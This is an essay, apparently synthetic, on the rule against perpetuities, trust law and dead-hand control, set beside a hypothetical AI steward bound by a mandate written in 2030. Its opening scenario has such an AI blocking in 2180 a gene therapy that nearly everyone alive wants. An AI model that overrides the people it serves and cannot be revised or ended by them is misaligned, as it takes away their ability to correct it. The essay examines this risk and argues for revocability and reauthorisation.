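# The rule against perpetuities, dead-hand control and how long an AI steward's mandate should last

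## Trusts, the wishes of the dead and the idea of an AI steward

Dead-hand control is control over property or people by the instructions of someone who has died. In English and American law it usually works through a trust, an arrangement in which one party holds property under binding terms for the benefit of others or for a purpose. Courts have long limited how far into the future such terms can reach, chiefly through the rule against perpetuities, which English judges began to develop in the seventeenth century. Advanced AI may raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Suppose that in 2030 a large majority of the world's adults approve instructions for an AI that is to look after humanity. The AI must keep certain weapons out of everyone's hands, hold the climate within a fixed range and block any change to human genes that parents could pass on to their children. By 2180 everyone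 who approved the instructions is dead, and the AI still follows them. Doctors can now safely remove an inherited disease, and nearly everyone alive wants them to do it, but the AI, working as designed, stops them because its instructions contain no exception.

### How a trust carries wishes past death

Lawyers have dealt with a small version of this for centuries. A widow who owns most of the shares in a family brewery might leave them to her brother in her will and direct him to keep them, pay the dividends to her son until the son dies, and then hand the shares to her granddaughter. The widow is the settlor, who sets up the trust and writes its terms. Her brother is the trustee, who holds and manages the property under those terms. The son and granddaughter are the beneficiaries, the people he holds it for.

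An international convention on trusts, which the United Kingdom brought into its own law through the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987*, describes the same three-sided relationship. It adds that the assets form a fund separate from the trustee's own wealth, so the brother's creditors cannot take the brewery shares if he goes bankrupt, and his heirs do not inherit them if he dies. Legal title is in the name of the trustee or someone acting for him. The trustee has the power and the duty to manage the assets according to the terms of the trust, and must account for how he does so. The convention also covers trusts for a purpose, such as charities, that have no particular person as beneficiary.

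Ten years after the widow's death, the brewery is losing money, and the son asks his uncle, the trustee, to sell it. The uncle thinks a sale makes sense, but he has to refuse unless a court lets him depart from the terms of the will. When he retires, a solicitor takes over as trustee and is bound by the same terms. Nobody can ask the widow whether she meant her instruction to apply even if the brewery was losing money.

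Her control has limits. In England, under the rule in *Saunders v Vautier*, the beneficiaries of a trust can end it and take the property if all of them are adults and all agree. Once the granddaughter turns eighteen, she and her father can together end the trust against the widow's wishes. The perpetuity period also limits how long a settlor can leave the ownership of property undecided. At common law, it is the lifetime of someone alive when the trust begins plus 21 years.

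### Mortmain

"Dead hand" translates *mortmain*, which came into English from the medieval Latin *mortua manus* through Old French. The term began as a complaint about the Church. Medieval kings and lords drew income from events in their tenants' lives, above all when an heir inherited. An abbey never died, came of age or committed treason, so land that passed to an abbey stopped producing this income for good. In 1279 a statute of Edward I forbade religious houses, or anyone else, to deal in land in a way that would bring it *ad manum mortuam*, to a dead hand. The *Middle English Dictionary*, which defines *morte-main* as inalienable tenure of property, gives those words as its earliest quotation for the term. The king could still license a transfer, and the same entry quotes a parliamentary record of 1464 about one such licence.

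The reason the hand was called dead is less clear. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in 1765 that Sir Edward Coke had offered many conjectures, but that he himself found a different one more probable. On his account, the law counted monks and nuns who had taken their vows as dead, so the land they held was in dead hands.

On either account, the medieval complaint was about a holder that could not die. Modern lawyers mostly use "dead hand" for the other problem, a giver who has died but whose terms still apply. An AI with a lasting mandate would raise both problems, because it would not die and would still be bound by the instructions of people who had. Human trustees, by contrast, grow old and retire, and each successor reads the terms from a younger generation's point of view.

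### The generation that writes the mandate as settlor

An AI steward is an advanced AI system with lasting responsibility for human interests and the power to act on its own judgement within its mandate, the terms that set its powers, aims and limits. The generation that writes the mandate is the settlor, as the widow was. The AI is the trustee, and people who live later are the beneficiaries. Like the granddaughter, they had no say in the wording.

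The comparison fits only some kinds of AI. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises two of the kinds he distinguished. A "genie" carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A "sovereign" acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A genie hardly raises the problem of dead-hand control, because once the last person with the right to command it has died, it finishes its current job and waits. A steward is a sovereign that works within written limits.

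A trustee is one kind of fiduciary, the term political theorists use for anyone who holds power over another's affairs and must use it for that person's good. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks which theories of government would still work if the governor were far more capable than the governed, and finds that fiduciary theory most easily accommodates an AI governor. Under this theory, the governed need not have chosen their fiduciary, just as the granddaughter did not choose her great-uncle, but the fiduciary must act in their interest and the arrangement must remain revocable. Rost doubts that this last condition would hold up in practice, since people can use a power to revoke sensibly only if they can judge how the agent is performing. The son in the brewery family can hire an accountant to go through his uncle's books, but it is much less clear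 whom he would hire to check an AI that understands him far better than he understands it.

The mandate at first differs from the widow's will in that its writers are alive when it takes effect and benefit from it. For some time they are both settlors and beneficiaries, and there is nothing strange about an AI doing what living people have told it to do. The mandate becomes a form of dead-hand control gradually, as its writers die.

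A toy calculation shows roughly how quickly the people who wrote a mandate would die out. It assumes that everyone lives to exactly 80, that the number of births never changes, and that every adult of 18 or over helps write the mandate in 2030. The writers then make up 62 of the 80 age groups, about 78 per cent of the population, and the rest are children living under terms they did not write. The writers fall to half the population by 2052 and half of the adults by 2061, and the last of them dies in 2092. Real lifespans vary, but even an 18-year-old in 2030 who matched the longest life on record, 122 years, would die in 2134.

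So it matters a great deal who holds the power to change the text. The convention on trusts expressly allows a settlor to reserve certain rights and powers over a trust. If the writers of a mandate kept the power of amendment for themselves, it would shrink as they died and end with the last of them, probably at about the time when people most wanted to use it. They could avoid this by giving the power to whoever is alive at the time.

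The most serious weakness of the comparison concerns ownership. The widow owned the brewery shares. Her granddaughter had no claim to them, and if the conditions are foolish she can refuse the gift and be, at worst, about where she would have been without it. A generation that writes a mandate for a whole society does not own what it puts conditions on. The medicine, climate and weapons of 2180 are the affairs of the people living then. This seems to make a dead hand harder to justify in a mandate than in a will. However, earlier generations also hand down things of great value, such as a world without engineered plagues, and a binding mandate might be what preserves them.

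*Saunders v Vautier* lets a family end a trust if all the beneficiaries are adults and agree. A mandate for humanity could not be ended this way, because its beneficiaries will always include children and people not yet born, and they will never be unanimous. In a family trust, an English court can consent to a change on behalf of children and the unborn. Someone would have to do the same for a society, and trust law has no obvious candidate.

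It can also be unclear whether the AI is the trustee at all. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) applies fiduciary theory to today's AI assistants and places the duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour on the developer. The developer designs the assistant, controls its memory and behaviour and can change either at will, while the user relies on the developer's continuing good judgement. Under Lange's test, the duties fall on whoever exercises the discretion. Applied to a steward, the test implies that if a company can rewrite the AI overnight, the company is the real trustee, and its living managers are a greater risk to later generations than the dead are. The AI counts as trustee only to the extent that nobody keeps such control over it.

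### One person's money and a whole society

People who worry about AI and the wishes of the dead may be thinking of a private arrangement, in which an AI manages the money of one person who has died, or a society-wide one, in which an AI looks after a society under a mandate from an earlier generation.

| | Family trust | Private case | Society-wide case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlor | The widow | One person, now dead | The generation that writes the mandate |
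| Trustee | Her brother, later a solicitor | The AI, or a human trustee who relies on it | The AI |
| Beneficiaries | Her son and granddaughter | Heirs, or a cause the dead person chose | Everyone, at first including the writers |
| Subject of the terms | Brewery shares | One fortune | Matters that the whole society shares |
| Authority above the trustee | Courts and legislature | Courts and legislature | Whatever institutions keep power over the AI |

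Most of the difference is in the bottom row. Heirs who dislike the terms of a private trust can earn their own money, go to court or press the legislature to change trust law, because the dead person does not control the rest of society. Under a society-wide mandate, the court and the legislature may be subject to the AI's terms. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a private fortune that grew large enough could give its manager power over people who had never heard of the donor, but most arguments clearly concern either private trusts or society-wide mandates.

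Rost sets out a restrained version of the society-wide case. An AI far more capable than any person or institution has a role in government, which a constitution confines to a named domain, such as watching for existential risks or verifying compliance with treaties. National, regional and local institutions keep authority over everything else. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the role, and the arrangement must come up for reauthorisation at regular intervals. The AI in the 2030 example lacks these last two safeguards, so the people of 2180 have no remedy.

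Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider a far less restrained version in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). They argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue fixed aims for millions of years. Their examples include keeping future decisions democratic, enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, making sure that people revere a particular religion, and always doing what some particular group of humans would have wanted. The last is close to pure dead-hand control. Such an institution could cause lock-in, an event after which some feature of the long-term future is far less open to change than before. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly suggests that advanced AI could let people make strongly binding commitments of indefinite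 length.

Finnveden and his co-authors claim feasibility, not likelihood. They allow that almost no one might want to build an institution whose goal its builders could not later change. This is only partly reassuring, because a goal that its makers can revise for as long as they live may still be beyond their grandchildren's power to change.

No AI holds the society-wide role today. Rost proposes no implementation and does not claim that any would be feasible or desirable. The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* depends on a solution to the alignment problem, the problem of controlling what an AI intends and does, and the paper says that no solution yet exists. Present systems would also make poor trustees for a promise meant to last 150 years. Cheong (2026) explains in *Would You Marry Superintelligence?* that what passes for memory in most chatbots sits largely outside the model, in stored text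 that the software feeds back in when a conversation resumes, and that the company behind the chatbot can alter or end it. OpenAI did so in 2026, when it retired its model 4o while facing eight lawsuits and despite the grief of users who had grown attached to it.

If a society ever writes a mandate for an AI steward, it will have to decide in the text whether the mandate lapses on a fixed date, whether it continues only if the living vote to renew it, and whether the living can end it whenever they choose.

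## How the rule against perpetuities works

In the *Duke of Norfolk's Case* of 1682, an English court had to decide how long a family settlement could leave the ownership of property open. The court ruled only on that settlement, and later judges took another 150 years to fix the exact limit.

### The Duke of Norfolk's Case

In 1647 the Earl of Arundel put a 200-year lease of the barony of Greystoke in trust. His eldest son, Thomas, was mentally incapable and unlikely to marry, so the earl expected his title to pass eventually to his second son, Henry. Henry and his male heirs would receive the profits at first. If Thomas died childless in Henry's lifetime and the earldom came to Henry, the barony would go to a younger brother, Charles, and his male heirs. If that line failed, it would go to the other brothers in turn.

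Thomas died childless. Henry, by then Duke of Norfolk, persuaded the trustee to hand the lease over to him, and Charles sued. Three chief judges advised the Lord Chancellor, Lord Nottingham, that the gift to Charles was void. Nottingham decided for Charles anyway. His reasons appeared in 1685 as *The Arguments of the Right Honourable, the late Lord Chancellor Nottingham*.

Nottingham and the judges agreed that the law would not tolerate a perpetuity, which Nottingham described as a chain of future interests that the person in possession has no power to cut off. He said such settlements "fight against God" because they claim a stability that human affairs do not have. He thought Charles's gift was not a perpetuity because it depended on whether Thomas would die childless while Henry lived, which would be known by the time Henry died. All the judges accepted that the gifts to the brothers after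 Charles were void, because they would begin only when Charles's male line ran out, and that might take centuries.

Nottingham knew that his critics would ask whether a condition could stay open for 21 years, a hundred, or as long as Westminster Hall stood. He replied, "I will stop wherever any visible inconvenience doth appear", which left the limit to later judges. *Perpetuities in Arizona*, a law review article, lists some of the steps they took. In 1697 a court accepted a period of two lives plus one year, and in 1736 a period of one life plus the childhood of someone alive when that life ended. In 1797 another court allowed for a pregnancy at either end of the period. By 1833 the House of Lords had settled that a donor could add 21 years to the lives whether or not any child was growing up in that time.

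### Gray's sentence

The usual statement of the rule comes from John Chipman Gray, a Harvard law professor who published a treatise on it in 1886 and reworded his definition in the second edition of 1906. Gray wrote that "no interest is good unless it must vest, if at all ..." when the interest is created. Nearly every word of this definition has a technical meaning.

An interest is a right in property, and Gray's rule applies to future rights that depend on something uncertain. In the brewery family, the widow's son was entitled to the dividends from the day she died, so the rule does not apply to his right.

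A future right vests when it belongs to a known person and doesn't depend on any uncertain event. The granddaughter must wait until her father dies to receive the shares, but his death is certain and the will names her without any condition, so her right vested on the day the widow died. vLex's *Rule against Perpetuities* uses a similar family to show that the rule concerns when a right vests, which may be decades before anyone enjoys the property. If the widow had left the shares "to my granddaughter if she qualifies as a brewer", the right would have stayed contingent until she qualified.

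Even that gift would be valid, because of the words "if at all" in the rule. The granddaughter may never qualify, but if she does, it will be in her own lifetime. The rule requires only that, by the deadline, her right has either vested or become impossible.

The word "must" makes the rule harsh. A court applying the common-law rule judges the gift as of the day it takes effect and asks whether it could possibly vest too late. If it could, however improbably, the gift is void from the start, and later events cannot save it.

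A life in being is a person alive when the gift takes effect, which for a will is when the person who made it dies. A child conceived by then counts if it is later born. The person whose life sets the deadline, called the measuring life, need not receive anything. The Ministry of Justice's explanatory notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* (2009) give the example of a gift to the first of A's great-great-grandchildren to play chess with B. The gift is valid even though none of these descendants has been born yet, because any game with B must take place during B's lifetime.

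Lawyers often say that the life in being can be anyone or any group of people. Becker, in *Understanding the Rule Against Perpetuities in Relation to the Lawyer's Role*, points out that this is advice for someone drafting a gift, who can name whatever lives he likes. It is much less helpful to someone testing a gift already made. Waggoner, the law professor who drafted the American uniform statute on perpetuities, describes that task more clearly in *Congress Promotes Perpetual Trusts* (2014). He says that a measuring life is really a validating life. The lawyer looks for people whose deaths guarantee that the gift will vest or fail within the permitted period, and if there are none, the gift is invalid.

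The test also has a formal version. Let *T* be the date on which the right either vests or becomes impossible, and let *D* be the date on which the last member of some group of people alive at the start dies. Leaving pregnancies aside, the gift is good if there is a group for which

*T* ≤ *D* + 21 years

in every possible course of events. To defeat a gift, a lawyer looks for one course of events in which everyone alive at the start has died, 21 years have passed, and the question is still open.

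### Three gifts

A man dies in 2000, leaving two grown children and a will that gives a fund to those of his grandchildren who reach 21. The gift is valid even though some of them may not be born for another thirty years. The man will have no more children, so every grandchild will be a child of one of those two, and must reach 21, if at all, within 21 years of that parent's death. His two children are the validating lives. If he had set up the same trust irrevocably while he was alive, it would have failed, because he might have had a third child afterwards, whose own children might have reached 21 too late.

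If the age were 25 instead, the gift would be void. The man's daughter might have a baby in 2001, and an accident in 2002 might kill her, her brother and every other relative who was alive in 2000. The perpetuity period would then end in 2023, but the baby would not turn 25 until 2026. Measuring the period by the life of someone outside the family would not save the gift, since that person might also have died in 2002. The gift is void even if no accident happens and the man already had a 24-year-old grandchild when he died. At common law a gift to a group of this kind is void for every member if it is void for any, so the 24-year-old loses her share because a grandchild born later might turn 25 too late.

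The third gift fails because the common-law judges presumed that a person of any age could have a child. A testator leaves a house to his 80-year-old sister for life, then to her children for their lives, and then to whichever of her grandchildren are alive when the last of her children dies. She has two sons in their fifties. If she has no more children, the grandchildren who inherit will be known when the second son dies. But the law presumes that she might have a third child after the testator's death. That child would not be a life in being, and might outlive everyone in the family who was alive when the testator died by more than 21 years. The gift to the grandchildren is therefore void.

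This presumption goes back to *Jee v. Audley*, a 1787 English case. A will gave £1,000 to the daughters of John and Elizabeth Jee if Mary Hall's descendants died out. The Jees were "of very advanced age" and had four daughters, who asked the court to secure the money for them. The gift would have been valid if only those four could ever benefit, since they could receive it only in their own lifetimes. But the court agreed with their opponents that the will also covered any daughter born later, and it struck down the gift.

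In the middle of the twentieth century, the Harvard professor W. Barton Leach used the name "fertile octogenarian" for the problem that the rule treated a woman of any age as able to have a child. He grouped it with the "unborn widow", the possibility that a man will marry someone not yet born when the trust began, and the possibility that an executor will take more than 21 years to settle an estate. These possibilities defeated gifts that would almost certainly have vested in time, and Leach called them traps for the unwary. In England, Parliament addressed the first problem in 1964 by presuming that a woman over 55 cannot have a child.

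### Royal lives

A drafter who understands the rule can avoid most of this trouble by naming the measuring lives in the document. The people named don't need any connection to the gift, so a good choice is a large family that includes some infants and whose deaths are easy to trace. English lawyers chose the royal family. A typical clause sets the deadline at 21 years after the death of the last survivor of the descendants of Queen Victoria living when the testator dies. Naming a long-dead monarch brings in distant cousins, some of them probably babies.

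The clause is still in use. In 2023 the Walt Disney Company signed an agreement with the public body that governed the land around its Florida parks. The agreement was to last forever or, if a court would not allow that, until 21 years after the death of the last survivor among the descendants of King Charles III alive at the time of signing. The youngest of them was a granddaughter born in 2021. If she outlives the others and dies at 100, the period will end in 2142.

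Courts do not let a will measure time by the lives of a group so large that nobody could tell when its last member had died, such as everyone now alive in the world. If the youngest member of an allowed group were born in 2030 and lived to the record age of 122, that person would die in 2152, and the outer limit would be 21 years later, in 2173.

### What the rule does not limit

The rule limits how late a right may vest, but not how long a trust may last or a trustee may serve.

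Suppose a woman dies in 2030 and leaves a fund in trust. The trustee must pay the income to her son for life, and then to any of her grandchildren who reach 21, for their lives. After that, the capital goes to a nephew named in the will. The son has a daughter in 2060. She reaches 21 in 2081 and is entitled to income until she dies, aged 100, in 2160. The nephew's heirs then receive the capital. The trust has lasted 130 years without breaking the rule, because every right under it had vested by 2081.

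Waggoner counts this as a flaw, arguing that if judges wanted to curb the control of the dead, they should have cared about when trusts end. An older article in the *Michigan Law Review*, *Should the Rule Against Perpetuities Discard Its Vest?*, calls the common-law rule's exclusive concern with vesting its most serious problem. The criticism is fair if the worry is old instructions, because a trustee in 2160 may still be following investment terms that a woman wrote before 2030. It has less force if the worry is uncertain ownership, since everyone with a right to the fund is known from 2081 onwards. In England they could also agree to end the trust early under *Saunders v Vautier*.

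The rule does not depend on who the trustee is. Trust companies, which can exist indefinitely, already serve as trustees. Replacing the widow's brother with an AI that has no set lifespan would not affect the validity of the gifts in her will.

### Wait-and-see and fixed periods

Most of the reforms of the last century targeted the requirement that a gift be certain to vest in time. Under the approach called wait-and-see, a court waits, and the gift fails only if it becomes clear that the right cannot vest in time. England adopted this approach in 1964. The Ministry of Justice gives the example of a gift to the first of A's children to become a doctor, where none of them is a doctor yet. At common law the gift is void at once, because a child of A might qualify more than 21 years after A's death. Under the 1964 Act it fails only if no child has qualified within 21 years of A's death.

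Wait-and-see made it unclear whose lives should set the waiting period. Waggoner explains that the common law had identified measuring lives only for gifts that passed the test, while wait-and-see was meant for gifts that failed it. In 1979 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers that publishes model statements of the law, approved wait-and-see, and its resulting text listed the people whose lives would count. The list was controversial, and neither courts nor legislatures adopted it.

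The American uniform statute of 1986 avoided the dispute by setting a fixed period of 90 years, which its drafters chose as a cautious approximation of a life in being plus 21 years. Under the version in the Alaska Legislature's *Adopting the Uniform Statutory Rule Against Perpetuities* (1994), a future right is valid if it is certain to vest or end within 21 years of the death of "an individual then alive", which is the old test. A right that fails this test still has 90 years in which to vest or end. If it has done neither by then, a court must rewrite the gift so that it fits within the 90 years. More than half the states enacted the statute, though some states have since abolished the rule or extended the period to centuries.

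In England, section 5 of the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* sets the period at "125 years (and no other period)", which overrides any different period written into a trust. Wait-and-see still applies. The Act mostly governs trusts that take effect from April 2010 onwards, so older ones may still depend on royal lives. If it is too hard to find out whether the people named in an older trust are all dead, the Act lets the trustees choose a fixed period of 100 years instead.

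| Law | When the court decides | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Common law | On the day the gift takes effect | A life in being plus 21 years |
| England, 1964 Act | Wait-and-see | The common-law kind of period, or up to 80 years if the settlor chooses a fixed one |
| US uniform statute, 1986 | On the day the gift takes effect, then wait-and-see if it fails | The common-law period, or 90 years |
| England, 2009 Act | Wait-and-see | 125 years |

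The three gifts would be much more likely to succeed today. Under the 2009 Act, the grandchildren who must reach 25 have 125 years from the testator's death to do so, and the theoretical possibility that an 80-year-old will have a child no longer invalidates a gift. But some gifts can now stay open long after everyone the testator knew has died.

### A gift to the generation that ends the AI's stewardship

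A donor in 2030 appoints an AI steward to manage a large fund. She wants people to be able to take the money back when they no longer want the AI to run it, so she writes that the fund shall go "to whichever generation first agrees to end the AI's stewardship". This exit clause is void at common law, even though it looks sensible.

The right is contingent because nobody knows who will receive the fund or whether the condition will ever be met. To save the clause, a lawyer would have to identify people alive in 2030 and show that the question is certain to be settled within 21 years of their deaths. No such people exist, because everyone alive then might die content with the AI, and the generation of 2200 might be the first to want it gone. The words "if at all" do not help, because the condition never becomes impossible while the AI is running and there are people to object to it. The Ministry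 of Justice's example of a gift "to the first person to land on Mars" has the same defect. The donor's wording is also vague, because a court could not easily decide who belongs to a generation or when it has agreed.

A court that finds a future gift too remote strikes out that gift and usually leaves the earlier rights standing. The law allows a charity to last forever, so if the court treated the stewardship as one, it could strike out the gift to the later generation and let the stewardship continue. The AI would then stay in charge of the money after the donor meant its control to end.

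Wait-and-see would save the clause for a time. Under the American uniform statute, a generation that agreed by 2120 could take the fund, and under the English Act the deadline would fall in 2155. The right would lapse after the deadline, although the people of 2180 may want it more than anyone before them. Giving later generations a power over the fund might not solve this. Under the English Act, holders of a special power, who can choose only among a limited group of recipients, must use it within the 125 years.

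The donor could have avoided the common-law problem by adding a royal lives clause, so that the fund went to the first generation to agree no later than 21 years after the last of the named people died. The clause for taking the fund back would then be valid, and the right to do so would end at about the same time as under the English Act.

This analysis assumes that the AI manages property, because the rule does not apply to a mandate over a whole society. The ban on heritable gene changes in the earlier example gives nobody a future right to an asset, so there is nothing to vest and no gift for a court to strike out. A legislature that wanted a comparable limit on an AI's mandate would have to write one, and it would probably want to limit how long the stewardship could last without restricting the ways to end it.

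### Measuring lives that do not end

A drafter might try to lengthen the period by naming the AI as the measuring life. If a court accepted this, a gift that had to vest within 21 years after the AI stopped running would be valid, and ownership of the fund could stay undecided for as long as anyone kept the AI running.

Courts would almost certainly refuse to accept an AI as a measuring life. The uniform statute requires "an individual", a word that American statutes ordinarily use for a human being. In a 1932 case about money left for the upkeep of a man's dogs, an Irish judge held that the lives must be human, because donors could otherwise choose long-lived animals such as carp or tortoises. That reason applies more strongly to an AI, since a period measured by lives is limited only because people die. Nottingham relied on that limit when he defended the gift to Charles on the ground that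 the contingency would soon "wear out".

An AI also has no clear date of death. A company may retire a model but keep a copy it could run again, or replace the model piece by piece until little of the original is left. Whoever controlled the copies could extend the perpetuity period by keeping one.

The blogger jefftk (2014), in *Perpetuities via Frozen Embryos?*, suggests that a settlor could make a trust perpetual by naming a frozen embryo as the measuring life and directing that it stay frozen. He notes that nobody has tried this in court. It seems to fail under the usual statement of the law, because an unborn child counts as a life in being only if it is later born, and this embryo never would be. A thawed embryo is a harder case. If the law treated it as in being from conception, a child born after 80 years in a freezer who then lived to 90 would give a period of about 190 years, including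 the 21 years the rule allows after a measuring life ends. McCrimmon, in *Gametes, Embryos and the Life in Being*, sets out arguments for and against counting an embryo and suggests that legislatures settle the matter.

The argument is less far-fetched than it was in 2014. In *LePage v. Center for Reproductive Medicine*, the Supreme Court of Alabama held that frozen embryos are "children" under the state's law on the wrongful death of minors. *The Dead Hand and Frozen Lives*, a recent article in the *Fordham Law Review*, warns that courts may apply this reasoning to wills and trusts, which could make the rule against perpetuities unstable. If an embryo is already a person while frozen, it no longer needs to be born to count under the rule. However, the ruling interpreted only the wrongful death law, and a court could easily limit it to that law.

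Frozen sperm and embryos can also defeat a gift that used to be safe. The gift to grandchildren who reach 21 was valid because the man could have no more children after he died. If he left frozen sperm, a child could be conceived from it thirty years later. That child would not be a life in being, and the child's own children might reach 21 after the period had ended. Leach foresaw this in 1962, when there was talk of storing astronauts' sperm to protect it from radiation in space. *Birth After Death* (2004) examines the problem and recommends reforms to preserve the purposes of the rule.

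Jefftk would replace the traditional rule with a fixed number of years, as England has done. Naming an embryo or an AI as the measuring life in an English trust would now have no effect on the period, which is 125 years whatever the document says. In an American state with the uniform statute, a lawyer could still argue that an embryo or an AI counts as a measuring life, because the traditional test still applies there alongside a 90-year period.

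## Why the law limits the wishes of the dead

Lawyers have written far more about how the rule against perpetuities works than about why anyone needs it. Those who defend limits on dead-hand control give five main reasons: settlors cannot foresee the future, each generation should have its turn to decide, property should be free to move to better uses, fortunes that never break up give a few families too much power, and the dead have no standing to govern the living. Someone can accept any one of these reasons and reject the rest, but each has to outweigh the reasons for obeying a will.

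### The case for obeying a will

*A Qualitative Theory of the Dead Hand* (Hirsch and Wang, 1992) examines the usual justifications for letting people leave property by will, most of which fail when the recipients are not yet born. The prospect of a legacy may encourage children to look after an ageing parent, but it cannot influence people who do not yet exist. A ban on ordinary wills would be hard to enforce because people would quietly give their property away before they died, but courts could enforce a ban on rights that begin in eighty years by refusing to uphold them. A mother probably knows which of her children most needs money, but she knows nothing about her unborn great-grandchildren. Blackstone thought the idea of a natural right to bequeath absurd, since a man with a right to control his property for one moment after death would have a right to control it for a million ages.

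The remaining justification for enforcing the wishes of the dead is that it encourages people to work and save. People may build up more wealth if they can provide for descendants they will never meet, and a trust that stops heirs from spending the capital keeps it available for investment. The size of these effects is uncertain. John Stuart Mill accepted that the hope of founding a dynasty had made some people work harder, but he thought that anyone able to make a large fortune had reason enough to do so anyway. Hirsch and Wang cite one economist who found strong evidence that people save in order to leave bequests and another who found none. Heirs who expect an inheritance may also work less.

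### Settlors cannot foresee the future

Sir Arthur Hobhouse, an English lawyer and former charity commissioner, attacked permanent endowments and family settlements in *The Dead Hand* (1880), a book of addresses. He argued that we can trust a settlor's affection and judgement only as far as the people and events he can see. Beyond them, Hobhouse thought, the settlor feels no natural affection, and events defeat even the wisest judgement.

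Mill had applied the same idea to charities in an 1833 essay on church and corporate property. He thought instructions should bind during the founder's life and for as long afterwards as a prudent man could be expected to see ahead. After that, the state should be free to put the money to better use. He complained that enforcing an old bequest to the letter turned a man's intention on a single day into a rule for centuries, when he might have changed his mind the next morning. Mill did not want to abolish endowments, and in 1869 he defended them as a way to pay for experiments in education that the majority would not support.

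The argument assumes that settlors fail to allow for their own ignorance. Jonathan Macey, an American law professor, disagrees. He says that people who set up trusts know that circumstances change, and that if they still want a restriction after taking this into account, courts should respect their property rights and enforce it. Hirsch and Wang answer that people plan badly for change. They tend to focus on one fact, such as a child's present needs, and they dislike thinking about their own death. But Hirsch and Wang add that this gives the state no reason to protect the settlor from her own mistake, because she is dead by the time it becomes apparent and cannot regret it. If rigid old terms are objectionable, it is because they hurt living people.

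A settlor who accepts that she is ignorant can easily remedy this by leaving the decisions to her trustee, and this point seems to deserve more weight than Macey's reply. The widow in the brewery family could have told her brother to invest as he thought best and to pay whichever of her descendants most needed money. Each later trustee would then decide using current knowledge, however old the trust was. The widow would still have fixed who was eligible, so a trustee could not help a neighbour in greater need than any of the family.

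Ignorance is also a weak reason to object to a decision to save for later generations. Hirsch and Wang point out that the widow's son would be little better than his mother at comparing his own needs with those of his unborn grandchildren. Nobody can make that comparison well until all of them have lived.

### Each generation should have its turn

Lewis Simes, an American law professor, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Public Policy and the Dead Hand* (1955). He assumed that people in every generation want to control their property and pass it on as they please, and that each generation's desires deserve similar weight. A generation that ties up its property permanently satisfies its own desires but frustrates those of later generations. Simes therefore wanted "a fair balance" between the living and their successors.

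The argument that dead-hand control is unfair to later generations was strongest when wealth meant land. In 1759 the Scottish judge Lord Kames warned that noblemen would keep buying land and binding it to their descendants until none was left for anyone else to buy. Hirsch and Wang reply that a modern generation can make its own wealth. Suppose each generation creates £100 million and consumes nothing it inherits. If wills can bind only the immediate heirs, the tenth generation controls £1 billion, but only for a short time. If wills can bind forever, it controls only the £100 million it made, but permanently. Either rule applies equally to every generation, so equal treatment is not a reason to prefer one over the other.

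This reply works only for things that people can make more of. A generation that inherits a tied-up share portfolio can build another one, but Kames's complaint still applies to things in fixed supply, such as coastline.

Even where the complaint applies, "a fair balance" does not determine how long control should last. Gallanis (2000), in *The Rule Against Perpetuities and the Law Commission's Flawed Philosophy*, also starts from a balance between the freedom of present and future generations, but suggests that the Law Commission should consider recommending the rule's abolition. Alexander (1985), in *The Dead Hand and the Law of Trusts in the Nineteenth Century*, raises a deeper difficulty. He argues that when a donor restricts what a recipient may do with a gift, a court has to protect the freedom of one or the other, and that a legal system that values everyone's freedom to dispose of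 property has no objective basis for choosing. He may be right that no formula follows from the value of freedom alone, but then defenders of perpetual trusts cannot derive their position from it any more than Simes can.

### Property should be free to move to better uses

Land does the most good when its owner can sell it to someone who will use it better. A condition that the land must remain a sheep farm, or doubt about who will own it in thirty years, puts buyers off. This obstacle to sale was the earliest reason lawyers gave for limiting dead-hand control.

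Hirsch and Wang explain why bargaining fails to remove wasteful restrictions in this setting, although economists usually expect it to. The public loses when land sits idle, but the loss is spread over too many people for them to organize and pay the settlor to change her mind. Unborn heirs cannot offer anything. A living heir could offer to give back part of the gift in return for freedom from the restrictions, but the settlor would refuse because she wants to make him better off.

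On their account, a restriction should last only while it is worth more to the settlor than it costs other people. Let *b*(*t*) be what she would pay to extend it through year *t*, and *c*(*t*) what the heirs and the public would pay to be rid of it that year. The right length is the year when

*b*(*t*) = *c*(*t*)

The restriction's benefit to the donor, *b*, falls over time because she cares less about people she will never meet. Its cost to later generations, *c*, rises as the world becomes less like the one she expected, so *c* eventually overtakes *b*. With invented figures, if *b* starts at £1,000 and falls by 3 per cent a year while *c* starts at £100 and rises by 3 per cent, they cross after about 38 years. If she cared ten times as much at the start, they would cross after about 77. Nobody can measure the real figures, and Hirsch and Wang leave open whether costs to later generations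 should count for less. They conclude only that no restriction on use is likely to be worth keeping forever.

Putting land in a trust removes much of the problem, because the trustee can usually sell it and buy something else. *Reply to Professor Maudsley*, a law review article, records that Simes and Leach, who disagreed about reform, both seemed to accept that the rule no longer served its main historical purpose of keeping land saleable. Simes still worried that cautious trustees would deprive new businesses of capital. But a trust can hold shares in companies that take risks, and if trusts avoid risky ventures, other investors have more reason to fund them.

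For Hirsch and Wang, then, the harm depends on what a settlor tries to control as well as on how long she controls it.

| What the settlor fixes | Example | Main cost | Hirsch and Wang's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of property outside a trust | The house must remain a school | The heir and the public both lose if another use becomes better | Limit more strictly, by a shorter period, a tax or a court's power to lift the condition |
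| Use of payments from a trust | Income only for college fees | The heir might need the money for something else | Limit, though less strictly |
| A particular investment | Keep the brewery shares | The fund declines with the business | Let courts override it |
| Management by a trustee free to invest | The trustee chooses the assets | Fees, and some risk of self-interest | Little need for a limit |
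| Fixed shares for unborn heirs | Half to each grandson's eldest child | Shares ignore need, though the terms encourage saving | A limit is defensible |
| Only the group who may benefit | The trustee pays any descendant in need | None that clearly justifies a limit | Could last forever, if a court can end it when it becomes uneconomic |

The common-law rule nearly reverses this order. A donor could give land to a town "for as long as it is a park", after which it would return to her heirs. American courts treated the heirs' right as already vested, so the rule did not apply and the condition could last forever unless a statute limited it. The rule is much more likely to invalidate a trust that lets the trustee choose among descendants, because nobody's right to a payment vests until the trustee decides to make it.

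### Concentrated wealth and power

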